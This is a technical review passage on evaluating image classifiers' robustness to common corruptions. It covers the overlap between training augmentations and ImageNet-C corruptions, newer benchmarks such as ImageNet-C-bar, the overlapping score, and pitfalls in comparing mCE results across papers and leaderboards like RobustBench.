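Salt-and-pepper noise and fog both count as unseen under the rule, but such a network performs very differently on them. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on 15 corruptions. Their list leaves out Gaussian noise and frost and includes speckle noise and Gaussian blur. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for each category of corruption. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image transformations. They removed brightness and contrast changes from it because both are in the benchmark.

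| Training | Noise (3) | Blur (5) | Weather (3) | Digital (4) | All 15 | All except noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1 | 75.1 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 77.3 | 80.6 |
| With white noise | 89.0 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 81.4 |
| With AutoAugment | 81.7 | 86.4 | 93.5 | 83.7 | 86.1 | 87.2 |

Training on white noise raised the overall average by 5.6 points, and about 5.0 of those came from the three noises. The gain was 25 points on noise and less than 1 point on everything else, which suggests that training had, in effect, partly exposed the network to the whole noise category. A strict reading of the rule would still count all three noises as unseen, because none of them is Gaussian noise.

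Yin and colleagues also trained networks on every corruption except one and tested them on the missing one. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54.3% for the ordinary network to 90.2%, because the training images still included other noises. No other corruption is as similar to fog, and accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. Leaving out a single corruption is therefore a weak test of generalisation if similar ones stay in the training set.

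The next table places some common augmentations on this scale. Most of the relatives in the last column come from *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021).

| Augmentation | Same distortion among the main 15 | Close relatives among the main 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and mirroring | None | None obvious |
| White noise | Gaussian noise | Shot noise, impulse noise |
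| Speckle noise | None | All three noises |
| Patch Gaussian (white noise in a square patch) | Gaussian noise, in part of the image | Shot noise, impulse noise, frosted glass blur |
| AutoAugment | Contrast and brightness, unless removed | Defocus blur |
| AugMix | None, after deliberate removal | Motion blur, impulse noise, JPEG compression |

AugMix excludes operations such as contrast and brightness changes to keep the training and test distortions apart. However, it overlays shifted copies of an image, which looks like motion blur, and uses solarisation, which inverts bright pixels and can leave specks like those of impulse noise. It also posterises images (reduces their number of colour levels), which Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) point out in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* looks similar to JPEG compression.

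Speckle noise is the clearest example of the rule's weakness. It is one of the four extra corruptions, so a model trained on it has formally seen none of the main 15. But when Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on it, the model's accuracy rose from 29% to 55% on Gaussian noise, from 27% to 58% on shot noise and from 24% to 49% on impulse noise.

### Training on one noise and testing on another

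Two well-known studies seem to disagree about how far noise training carries over.

Geirhos and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes, so random guessing would score 6.25%. Networks trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. Training on more kinds of distortion hardly helped. Two networks, each trained on every distortion except one type of noise, scored only 11 to 14% on the noise left out, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. A later review, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), cites these results as evidence of a large gap between networks and people.

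Rusak and colleagues found much better transfer. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding white noise to half the images in each batch. They tried many noise strengths, and σ = 0.5 worked best. The table gives accuracy in percent on the published ImageNet-C files. Brackets mark scores from models that had trained on one of the test corruptions, as in their paper.

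| Training | Clean | All 15 | The 12 that are not noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| White noise at ImageNet-C's five strengths | 76.1 | (49.2) | 45.2 |
| White noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | (49.4) | 47.1 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| Adversarial noise | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |

Training with noise of σ = 0.5 raised accuracy by 4.8 points on the 12 corruptions that are not noise, with almost no loss on clean images. The last column, which covers only those 12, is more informative than the overall score. The two white-noise models have almost the same accuracy over all 15 corruptions, but the one trained on exactly the benchmark's noise strengths is 1.9 points worse on the 12. The model trained with σ = 0.5 also beats AugMix overall, but is 3.3 points less accurate on the 12.

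The last row comes from a second method, in which one network learns to generate the noise that most disrupts the classifier while the classifier learns to resist it. Here the noise can form patterns up to three pixels wide. Rusak and colleagues left the model's score unbracketed because they considered this noise different enough from the benchmark's. The detailed results don't support that choice, because the model's whole advantage over simple white noise is in the noise category. It scores 64 to 65% on the three test noises, compared with 57 to 59% for the σ = 0.5 model, and is no better on the other 12 corruptions.

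Rusak and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the 2018 study to that study's "vastly higher noise severities". That is certainly true of the salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues drew the density for each training image from eight levels between 0 and 95%, which average 44%, while the highest density in ImageNet-C is 27%. Before adding uniform noise, they also converted images to greyscale and reduced the contrast to 30%, which makes the noise about 3.3 times as strong relative to the differences between light and dark in the image.

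The strength of the noise is unlikely to be the full explanation, because σ = 0.5 is stronger than anything in ImageNet-C. The clean images in each batch probably matter too. Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with noise of up to σ = 0.4 in every image, and its average accuracy on nine corruptions that are not noise rose by only 0.3 points, compared with about 5 points for the σ = 0.5 model from Rusak and colleagues. The ResNet-50 from Yin and colleagues lost 10 points on fog and 9 on contrast, while the σ = 0.5 model lost about 2 on fog and nothing on contrast. This comparison is rough, since Yin and colleagues corrupted their test images in memory instead of using the JPEG files. Starting from a trained network may also have helped, as Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained from scratch.

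The two studies also measured transfer differently. Geirhos and colleagues reported results at one intermediate level of each distortion, and at that level networks performed near chance on noise they had not been trained on. A modest improvement is easier to detect in an average over five levels that includes mild ones. At lower strengths, training on white noise helps against salt-and-pepper noise, as it did in the Noisy Feature Mixup tests.

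The results are therefore compatible, because training on one noise can help a lot with another at moderate strength and fail at extreme strength. Neither group separately varied all three of the noise strength, the clean images and the starting weights, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from each.

### Spatial frequencies

Yin and colleagues propose that noise training helps with some corruptions and harms others because corruptions affect different spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns with different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the image, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are fine detail such as edges and texture. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. White noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it obscures the fine detail first. Many blurs also affect mainly high frequencies,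 by removing them, whereas fog and reduced contrast mostly alter low ones.

Researchers tested how networks respond to each frequency by adding a single wave pattern of that frequency, at a fixed size, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and measuring the error. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with white noise or adversarial examples were far more robust at high frequencies but slightly worse at the lowest. Noise training seems to teach a network to rely less on fine detail and more on gradual changes across the image, which helps with noise and some blurs but hurts when fog alters those changes.

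A filter that removes fine detail from every image has a similar effect without training on noise. A network with this filter averaged 83.0% over the 15 corruptions, almost exactly the same as the noise-trained network. The filter improved accuracy on blur and pixelation but reduced it on fog (from 90.0% to 81.9%) and contrast (from 82.3% to 69.2%). On impulse noise, the filtered network scored 60.0%, well below the noise-trained network's 83.1%, so a general shift towards low frequencies doesn't explain all the benefit of noise training.

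Another experiment counts against explaining robustness by frequency alone. Yin and colleagues designed random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and trained a network on it. This should have improved accuracy on fog if matching frequencies were enough, but accuracy fell at every severity level, from 96.1% to 90.9% at level 1 and from 74.3% to 46.3% at level 5. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images carry most of their information in the low ones.

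*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) similarly describes robustness to high-frequency corruptions as fairly easy to gain through augmentation, though with a considerable loss of clean accuracy, and robustness to fog, haze and contrast as less straightforward. The drop in clean accuracy seems avoidable, since the σ = 0.5 model lost only 0.2 points on clean images. A good noise score is therefore weak evidence of robustness to fog, and can even accompany a worse fog result.

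### The distance between augmentations and corruptions

An augmentation can resemble a corruption in frequency. Mintun and colleagues looked for a more general measure of resemblance that would predict how much an augmentation helps with a given corruption.

They start with a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only ordinary augmentation. For an image x, let g(x) be the list of numbers in its last hidden layer. The effect of any transformation t, whether an augmentation or a corruption, is the average change it causes in those numbers:

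$$\phi(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[g(t(x)) - g(x)\big]$$

They average over 100 training images. They then draw a set A of 100,000 random transformations from the augmentation method and find the one closest to the average effect of the corruption c:

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\big\|\phi(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[\phi(c)]\big\|$$

The minimal sample distance, d, is the distance between the shift a corruption causes in a hidden layer and the closest shift caused by an augmented sample. Suppose the hidden layer had only two numbers, a corruption shifted them by (4, 0), and three augmented samples shifted them by (0, 3), (0, −3) and (3.5, 0). The average of the three augmented shifts is about 2.8 from the corruption's shift, but the closest is only 0.5 away, so d = 0.5.

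The minimum distance is a better guide than the distance between averages because networks learn well from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but error on impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero.

They then tested whether the distance d predicts error. They took nine basic transformations, five geometric and four affecting colour, and formed all 512 possible combinations, including the empty one. For each combination they trained a network and measured its error on CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and highest for impulse noise (0.90). It was weak for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27), so for these three a large distance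 is only weak evidence that the corruption is new to the model.

Including a few augmentations similar to the test corruptions matters much more than using them often. When Mintun and colleagues trained only on the AugMix samples closest to the test corruptions, accuracy was about 1 point higher than with ordinary AugMix, and when they trained only on the most distant samples, it was about 5 points lower.

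### ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar

If resemblance explains much of the progress on ImageNet-C, methods should do worse on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built two new test sets to check this, ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar, which they write with a bar over the final C. They chose the corruptions as follows:

1. Adapt 30 new corruptions from public image filters and noise generators, each at ten strengths that leave the image recognisable to people.
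2. Form 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions at five strengths each, keeping the ordinary network's average error within 1% of its error on the original benchmark.
3. For each new corruption in a set, find the distance to the nearest original corruption, and average these distances over the set.
4. Rank the 30 corruptions by how much they add to this distance, repeating the procedure several times, and keep the top ten.

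Without the second step, the procedure would mainly pick the hardest distortions, because stronger ones tend to be farther from everything else. Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection before looking at results for any augmentation method. The CIFAR-10 set includes a checkerboard that hides parts of the image, circular motion blur, ripples, bright sparkles and transverse chromatic aberration, a lens fault that separates the colours.

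The table gives error in percent, averaged over ten training runs on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. "Gain kept" is the improvement over ordinary training measured on the new set, divided by the improvement measured on the original set.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | Gain kept | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0 | 27.1 | | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
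| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 80% | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 70% | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 33% | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |

(The paper's main table gives AugMix's increase in error on CIFAR-10 as 5.9 points. The correct figure is 4.9, as in its appendix.)

AugMix and Patch Gaussian score equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is 4.2 points better on the new set. The broader augmentation methods keep more of their gains there, probably because a varied set of transformations is more likely to include one similar to a new corruption.

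Patch Gaussian's remaining gain on CIFAR-10 comes from one corruption. Its error on "blue noise sample", which scatters dark pixels over the image, is 9.0%, against 42.9% for ordinary training. Over the other nine corruptions, the two methods have almost the same average error, 25.5% and 25.4%. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that this corruption resembles impulse noise and that the large distance they measured for it may be a failure of their method. A set of corruptions designed to be different can therefore still include one that is similar to the training noise.

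The augmentation methods' losses could also mean that ImageNet-C-bar is harder for good models in general. To check this, the study tested five strong ImageNet models whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, by 2.3 to 3.4 points, and two did slightly worse. This supports the view that the methods lost ground mainly because their augmentations resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions, though other explanations remain possible. Training on images repainted in other styles also lost much of its advantage, and the distance measure doesn't cover that method.

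These findings also undermine the 2019 advice to tune on the four extra corruptions, which Mintun and colleagues consider too similar to the main 15 to be useful for validation. They liken augmentations to training examples and corruptions to test examples, with only about ten or fifteen of each. By that analogy, ordinary practice would call for separate validation and test corruptions that don't resemble each other.

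### The overlapping score

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure resemblance by its effect on trained networks. Two corruptions overlap if training on one makes a network more robust to the other. To score a pair c₁ and c₂, a tester trains three copies of the same network: m₁ with c₁ in the training images, m₂ with c₂, and a standard one with neither. The tester then measures the share of its clean accuracy that each network keeps under each corruption, called its robustness score R. The overlapping score is

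$$O = \max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the test corruption. Suppose the standard network keeps 50% of its clean accuracy under blur. Training on blur raises this to 90%, and training on noise instead raises it to 70%, so the first fraction is 20/40 = 0.5. If the fraction in the other direction is 0.25, the overlap is 0.375, compared with 1 for identical corruptions.

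Laugros and colleagues computed the overlap score for all pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions on 100 ImageNet classes, using two network designs that gave very similar results. The noises overlap strongly with each other. The corruptions that damage texture, including blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, also all overlap considerably. The benchmark therefore counts robustness to texture damage several times.

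They checked this on four models known to do well on ImageNet-C. Set 1 contains the eight corruptions with the most overlap (the noises, the blurs and pixelation), and set 2 contains the other seven. Two more corruptions, "border" and "obstruction", don't overlap with any of these 15. "Border" paints a band of one random shade around the image, and "obstruction" covers a square. The table gives corruption errors relative to AlexNet, so lower is better.

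| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylised images | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| Adversarial noise | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four models improved at least 1.8 times as much on set 1 as on set 2, and three of them got worse on both new corruptions, border and obstruction. DeepAugment, which makes new training images by distorting the internal values of another network, has the lowest errors on sets 1 and 2 but the highest on the two new corruptions.

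Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none already there. Under this rule, ImageNet-C would need far fewer noises and blurs, and border and obstruction would qualify. The rule makes sense for a general benchmark, but applied strictly it might leave very few corruptions, and which ones remain would depend on the order in which they were considered. The rule also ignores how much each corruption matters in practice. A phone maker whose cameras' main problems are noise and blur may want a test that emphasizes both.

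The score also can't show whether training on one corruption lowers accuracy on another or has no effect on it, because any negative total is set to zero. In some experiments, training on white noise greatly lowers accuracy on fog. A tester who cares about such side effects should look at the two fractions separately.

### A test with seen and unseen corruptions

A researcher can apply these findings with little extra work:

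1. List every distortion that the method uses, including those used to choose its settings.
2. If one of them belongs to or resembles a category in the benchmark, count the whole category as seen.
3. Report average accuracy on seen and unseen corruptions separately, beside the usual score over all 15.
4. Choose settings by clean accuracy or on corruptions from the seen categories, so that the unseen ones play no part in tuning.
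5. Test on a second benchmark, chosen in advance, and report it separately too.

Reported separately, Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network scores 89.0% on seen noise and 81.4% on unseen corruptions, compared with 64.1% and 80.6% for ordinary training. The method is useful against noise but makes little difference to unseen corruptions on average. That 0.8-point average gain combines large gains on pixelation and frosted glass blur with losses of 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast.

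To study transfer, a researcher could train on corruptions from three categories and test on the fourth, then repeat for each category. That takes four times as much training, which is practical on CIFAR. But the categories only roughly reflect how similar the corruptions are. In Mintun and colleagues' measurements, frosted glass blur behaves more like noise than blur, presumably because it shuffles pixels at random. A careful tester would therefore move it to the noise group. For a model trained on images collected from the web, it may be impossible to list everything the model has seen.

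Yang and colleagues follow part of this design in *Suppress and Diversify*, their 2026 paper on replacing a network's less stable early filters. They report a separate mCE for each of four test sets: ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2-C, ImageNet-C-bar, and ImageNet-3DCC, whose 12 corruptions account for the scene's three-dimensional structure. For an ordinary ResNet-50, their method lowers mCE from 76.7 to 72.4 on ImageNet-C, but only from 79.4 to 78.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. Combined with AugMix, it lowers mCE from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but raises it from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar.

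This pattern holds across the paper. The method improves the ImageNet-C score for all 28 combinations of network and training recipe in the two main ImageNet tables. On ImageNet-C-bar, it improves 16, leaves 2 unchanged and makes 10 worse. Many of these changes are below one point, so a different seed could reverse them, but the difference between 28 improvements and 16 is too large to dismiss as seed variation.

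Part of the explanation may be that some ImageNet-C corruptions are not fully unseen. The method finds stable filters by comparing their output on clean images with their output on images with altered contrast and added noise. The network's weights aren't trained on the altered images, but the choice of filters depends on them. The table, based on the paper's detailed results, separates the corruptions related to these changes from the rest for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe. All figures are mCE.

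| Test corruptions | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C: three noises and contrast | 62.7 | 54.4 |
| ImageNet-C: the other 11 | 67.9 | 64.1 |
| ImageNet-3DCC | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| ImageNet-C-bar | 66.1 | 65.0 |

The improvement is more than twice as large on the partly seen corruptions as on the other 11. Nearly all of the improvement on the partly seen corruptions comes from the noises, since contrast improves by only 0.4. Most of the gain on the other 11 comes from pixelation, where the score falls from 80.7 to 54.7. The scores on snow, fog and brightness get worse.

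Resemblance is probably not the only cause. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues used gradual, low-frequency disturbances to select the filters, instead of contrast changes and noise. A ResNet-18 then scored 34.8% on ImageNet-C, almost the same as the 34.9% with their usual choice and above the ordinary network's 32.9%.

Tuning is the weaker part of their design. They compared image alterations, similarity measures and shares of filters to keep by measuring accuracy on clean ImageNet, ImageNet-C and, in most cases, ImageNetV2-C. The two corrupted sets use the same 15 corruptions, so the scores on them may be slightly too favourable. The comparisons did not include ImageNet-C-bar or ImageNet-3DCC, so the smaller gains on those two sets are the better estimate of how the method would perform on a new corruption. The paper's headline figure averages all four sets, and half of it comes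 from the 15 corruptions used for tuning.

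## Comparing models across papers and leaderboards

Two published corruption scores can show which method is better only if the networks and tests are otherwise similar, and they often aren't. A different network or a newer training recipe can improve an ImageNet-C score by 10 points or more, and many new methods gain less than that.

### What has to match

Before comparing two scores, a reader should check the architecture, the training data and recipe, the image size, the corruption files, the scoring and the number of runs. Each pair of results in the table differs mainly in one of these. Some results come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, and from the leaderboard that Hendrycks and Dietterich keep in their benchmark's code repository.

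| What differs | Networks and test | Scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Ordinary ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101, ImageNet-C | mCE 76.7 and 62.2 | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| Training recipe | ResNet-50 with an older and a modern recipe, ImageNet-C | mCE 76.7 and 66.5 | Yang and colleagues |
| Training data | Adversarially trained Wide ResNet without and with extra images, CIFAR-10-C | 76.4% and 81.8% | RobustBench |
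| Corruption files | Noise-trained Inception v3 on JPEG files and in memory, Gaussian noise | 40.3% and 67.5% | Ford and colleagues |
| Training seed | Worst and best of eight ResNet-18s, ImageNet-C | 34.2% and 37.6% | Yang and colleagues |

Image size matters because larger images give a network more detail, and because resizing a corrupted image can smooth away some of its noise.

The same method on the same network can have different scores in different sources. For AugMix on a ResNet-50, the original paper reports an mCE of 68.4, the repository's leaderboard lists 65.3, and Yang and colleagues report 72.8. Different training settings probably explain the gaps. Whether a new method looks like an improvement can therefore depend on which baseline is used. When Yang and colleagues added their own method to AugMix, their score fell to 68.1. That is 4.7 points better than their AugMix baseline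 but 2.8 points worse than the repository's.

The safest way to compare a new method with an old one is to retrain the old one alongside it. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) goes further and tests every method under the same set of augmentation regimes on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, so that a method can't rank first merely because its designers chose a favourable regime.

The most confusing mismatches arise because mCE can mean either error relative to a reference network or plain average error. *AR2* (2025), on repairing networks that fail on a particular corruption, reports an mCE of 30.4% on CIFAR-10-C. Its scores must be relative to a reference network, because it gives plain fine-tuning a score of 166.0% on Gaussian noise, and no error rate can exceed 100%. If the 30.4% were a plain error rate, it would be worse than the 26.5% of RobustBench's ordinary network. *A Flat Minima Perspective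 on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) uses mCE for plain average error, even on ImageNet-C.

The reference network can also differ between papers. In *From Code to Field*, de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) tested five networks that diagnose diseases in mango leaves. They divided the networks' errors by those of ResNet-101, which they chose because it had the lowest clean accuracy of the five. A weak reference lowers every other network's mCE, so these scores can't be compared with those on ImageNet-C. Their average also covers 19 corruptions instead of 15, as does the average accuracy in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025).

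### The leaderboard in the ImageNet-C repository

Hendrycks and Dietterich's leaderboard removes some of these differences. Every entry uses a ResNet-50 trained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet and tested on images of 224 by 224 pixels. The repository's last update was in August 2022.

| Method | Standalone? | mCE | Clean error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment + AugMix | No | 53.6 | 24.2 |
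| Assemble-ResNet50 | No | 56.5 | 17.9 |
| Adversarial noise (3 × 3) | Yes | 63 | 23.9 |
| BlurAfterConv | Yes | 64.9 | 21.2 |
| AugMix | Yes | 65.3 | 22.5 |
| Stylized ImageNet | Yes | 69.3 | 25.4 |
| Group-wise Inhibition + augmentation | No | 69.6 | 22.4 |
| Patch Uniform | Yes | 74.3 | 24.5 |
| Group-wise Inhibition | Yes | 75.3 | 23.1 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | – | 76.7 | 23.9 |

The "Standalone?" column separates single techniques from combinations. Hendrycks and Dietterich consider the two equally valuable but not necessarily comparable. For example, Group-wise Inhibition beats the ordinary network by 7.1 points when combined with extra data augmentation, but by only 1.4 points alone. A reader who saw only the combined entry could easily attribute all 7.1 points to Group-wise Inhibition.

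Clean error also helps explain differences in mCE. Assemble-ResNet50's clean error is 6 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's, so some of its low mCE probably comes from better general accuracy. DeepAugment with AugMix has the lowest mCE, but its clean error is slightly higher than the ordinary network's, so better general accuracy can't explain its lead.

The leaderboard includes a warning about Patch Uniform, which adds uniform noise to part of each training image. The method lowered mCE by 6.3 points, from 80.6 for its original ResNet-50 baseline to 74.3, but the gain looks like only 2.4 points in the table, where the baseline is 76.7. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) also reports 80.6 for a ResNet-50 trained with a different codebase. Baselines with the same architecture can therefore differ by about 4 points.

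Only a new run from the common baseline would give a fair mCE for Patch Uniform. Subtracting its 6.3-point gain from the usual 76.7 would give 70.4, but that assumes a method gains the same amount from any starting point. Yang and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt this. Their method lowered the mCE of MobileNetV2, a small network, by 1.3 points under the older training recipe and by 7.6 under the modern one, although the two baselines were almost identical (86.2 and 86.1).

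The leaderboard also doesn't fix the training recipe. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a modern recipe that includes stronger augmentation, and it has an mCE of 66.5 before they apply their own method. That would place it sixth in the table.

### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) provides a standard comparison of models, mainly on adversarial robustness, and has separate leaderboards for common corruptions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The corruption score is plain accuracy, averaged over corruption types and severity levels. For CIFAR-10, the project also publishes the result for each corruption and level, so readers can compute other scores.

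An entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, though the copy itself may stay private. Croce and colleagues then evaluate the network independently of its designers. They can list a network temporarily without a copy, but they mark the result as unverified. There are also three technical rules:

- The network's output must in general respond to small changes in the image (it must have non-zero gradients).
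- The same image must always get the same answer, which rules out networks that use random numbers during testing.
- The network may not run an optimisation loop while it classifies an image.

These rules exist because some networks make standard adversarial attacks fail without being more robust. The rules have little effect on corruption tests of ordinary networks, but the last one excludes most test-time adaptation methods.

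RobustBench doesn't report training seeds. Neither its leaderboard nor its submission form includes the number of runs or the spread between them, so small gaps between entries are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The RobustBench paper reports variation across the random seeds of its adversarial attack, not across training seeds.

The table shows selected entries from the 23 on the CIFAR-10-C leaderboard as it stood in August 2025. Figures are accuracy in percent.

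| Rank | Method | Network | Clean | Corrupted | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ensemble of pruned networks | WideResNet-18-2 | 96.56 | 92.78 | 2021 |
| 2 | NoisyMix | WideResNet-28-4 | 96.73 | 92.78 | 2022 |
| 3 | Adversarial augmentations (extra data) | ResNet-50 | 94.93 | 92.17 | 2021 |
| 4 | One pruned network, with AugMix | WideResNet-18-2 | 96.66 | 90.94 | 2021 |
| 7 | AugMix | ResNeXt-29 | 95.83 | 89.09 | 2020 |
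| 9 | AugMix | WideResNet-40-2 | 95.08 | 88.82 | 2020 |
| 15 | Gaussian noise in half of each batch | PreActResNet-18 | 93.24 | 85.04 | 2021 |
| 23 | Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 73.46 | – |

The top two entries tie, but the first averages several networks, each with 95% of its weights removed, while NoisyMix uses only one. When only one network can be run, NoisyMix leads the best single pruned network by 1.84 points.

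The model at rank 15 was trained on Gaussian noise, one of the test corruptions. RobustBench allows this and mentions it in a note under the paper's title, but readers who see only a copied rank or score won't see the note.

On CIFAR-100-C, the pruned ensemble is again the best of the downloadable models that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, with 71.08%. Their list covers only part of the leaderboard and has no CIFAR-100 version of NoisyMix. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports that NoisyMix ranks first on both CIFAR leaderboards.

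A small processing step can change the ranking on a leaderboard. Until May 2022, the ImageNet leaderboard's software enlarged ImageNet-C images to 256 by 256 pixels and cropped them to the central 224 by 224, although the files were already 224 by 224. This smoothed the images and discarded about 23% of their area. Removing the step swapped the first and second entries.

ImageNet scores on RobustBench also seem to come from 5,000 images instead of the full 50,000. The project's example command uses that number, and all 12 clean accuracies in its ImageNet corruption list are multiples of 0.02%, as they would be with 5,000 images. The standard error of a score near 50% could then be as high as 0.7 points, so the order of NoisyMix (53.28%) and the network from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (52.90%) is uncertain. Both are ResNet-50s, so much of the gap between them and the leader, a vision transformer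 with 67.55%, may come from the architecture.

### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

The newest entries on the CIFAR-10-C leaderboard date from 2022, so newer results have to come from papers. The table lists the strongest CIFAR results and several recent ones on ImageNet-C, all without test-time adaptation.

| Test | Score | Network and training | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 93.54% accuracy | Synthetic and stylised images | December 2025 |
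| CIFAR-100-C | 74.9% accuracy | Synthetic and stylised images | December 2025 |
| ImageNet-C | mCE 50.7 | ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe, robust filters | August 2026 |
| ImageNet-C | mCE 61.5 | ResNet-50, modern recipe, robust filters | August 2026 |
| ImageNet-C | mCE 72.4 | ResNet-50, older recipe, robust filters | August 2026 |
| ImageNet-C | 46.5% accuracy | ResNet-50, AWR with strong augmentation | August 2026 |

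The CIFAR results come from Siedel and colleagues. They mix the real training images with images from a set of one million made by a generative model, keeping the number of images per epoch unchanged. A second network then repaints some of them in the style of randomly chosen paintings. The repainting makes the synthetic images less like real photographs by a standard measure, yet it improves training. Siedel and colleagues attribute the improvement to the generated images having reliable shapes but flawed textures, which the repainting replaces.

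Their 93.54% is only 0.76 points above the top RobustBench score, and the two results may differ in the network used and the corruptions averaged. Their main network has the same design as NoisyMix's, but they also test others, including a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and the paper's abstract doesn't name the network that scored 93.54%. They average over all 19 corruptions except in direct comparisons with RobustBench, where they use the main 15.

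RobustBench's extra-data mark also complicates comparisons. In one adversarial entry, RobustBench doesn't count a million synthetic images as extra data. But it does mark the third-placed CIFAR-10-C entry, because that method relies on networks pretrained on other datasets. By the same reasoning, the result from Siedel and colleagues would carry the mark, because their repainting network uses an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. NoisyMix's result does not carry it.

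Yang and colleagues' method keeps and varies a network's most stable early filters. With it, ConvNeXt-base reaches an mCE of 50.7 on ImageNet-C, which beats every entry in the repository's table. But ConvNeXt-base scored 53.6 without the method, the same as the table's best ResNet-50, which used the older combination of DeepAugment and AugMix. Yang and colleagues' best ResNet-50 did much worse, at 61.5. The older combination isn't better for every purpose, though, since DeepAugment did badly on the border and obstruction corruptions that Laugros and colleagues designed.

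*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) reports accuracy instead of mCE. Its AWR method reached 43.1% with a ResNet-50, and 46.5% when strong augmentation was added. The second figure is 7.3 points above the baseline, which implies a baseline of 39.2%. This matches the ordinary ResNet-50 in Rusak and colleagues' tests, so a comparison with that study is more credible. AugMix scored 48.3% in those tests.

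### Large pretrained models

Many of the strongest classifiers are now pretrained on huge image collections. Researchers then either fine-tune the whole network on ImageNet or freeze it and train only a simple final layer, known as a linear probe. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) summarises earlier findings that fine-tuned pretrained models are substantially more robust than models trained from scratch. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a linear probe on its network, which was pretrained without labels, gave the best ImageNet-C result in its comparison, but notes that some of the other models' results come from a slightly different protocol.

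A high ImageNet-C score from a web-trained model is hard to interpret. ImageNet-C was a test of unseen corruptions for networks trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Images collected from the web include grainy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed ones, so a web-trained model's training data may include thousands of examples of each, even if nobody added corruptions deliberately.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, give three pieces of evidence that this is a real problem. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is how far apart two image collections are in a trained network's internal values, and found that LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from their new test set. Finally, large models did much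 better on ImageNet-C than on the new set.

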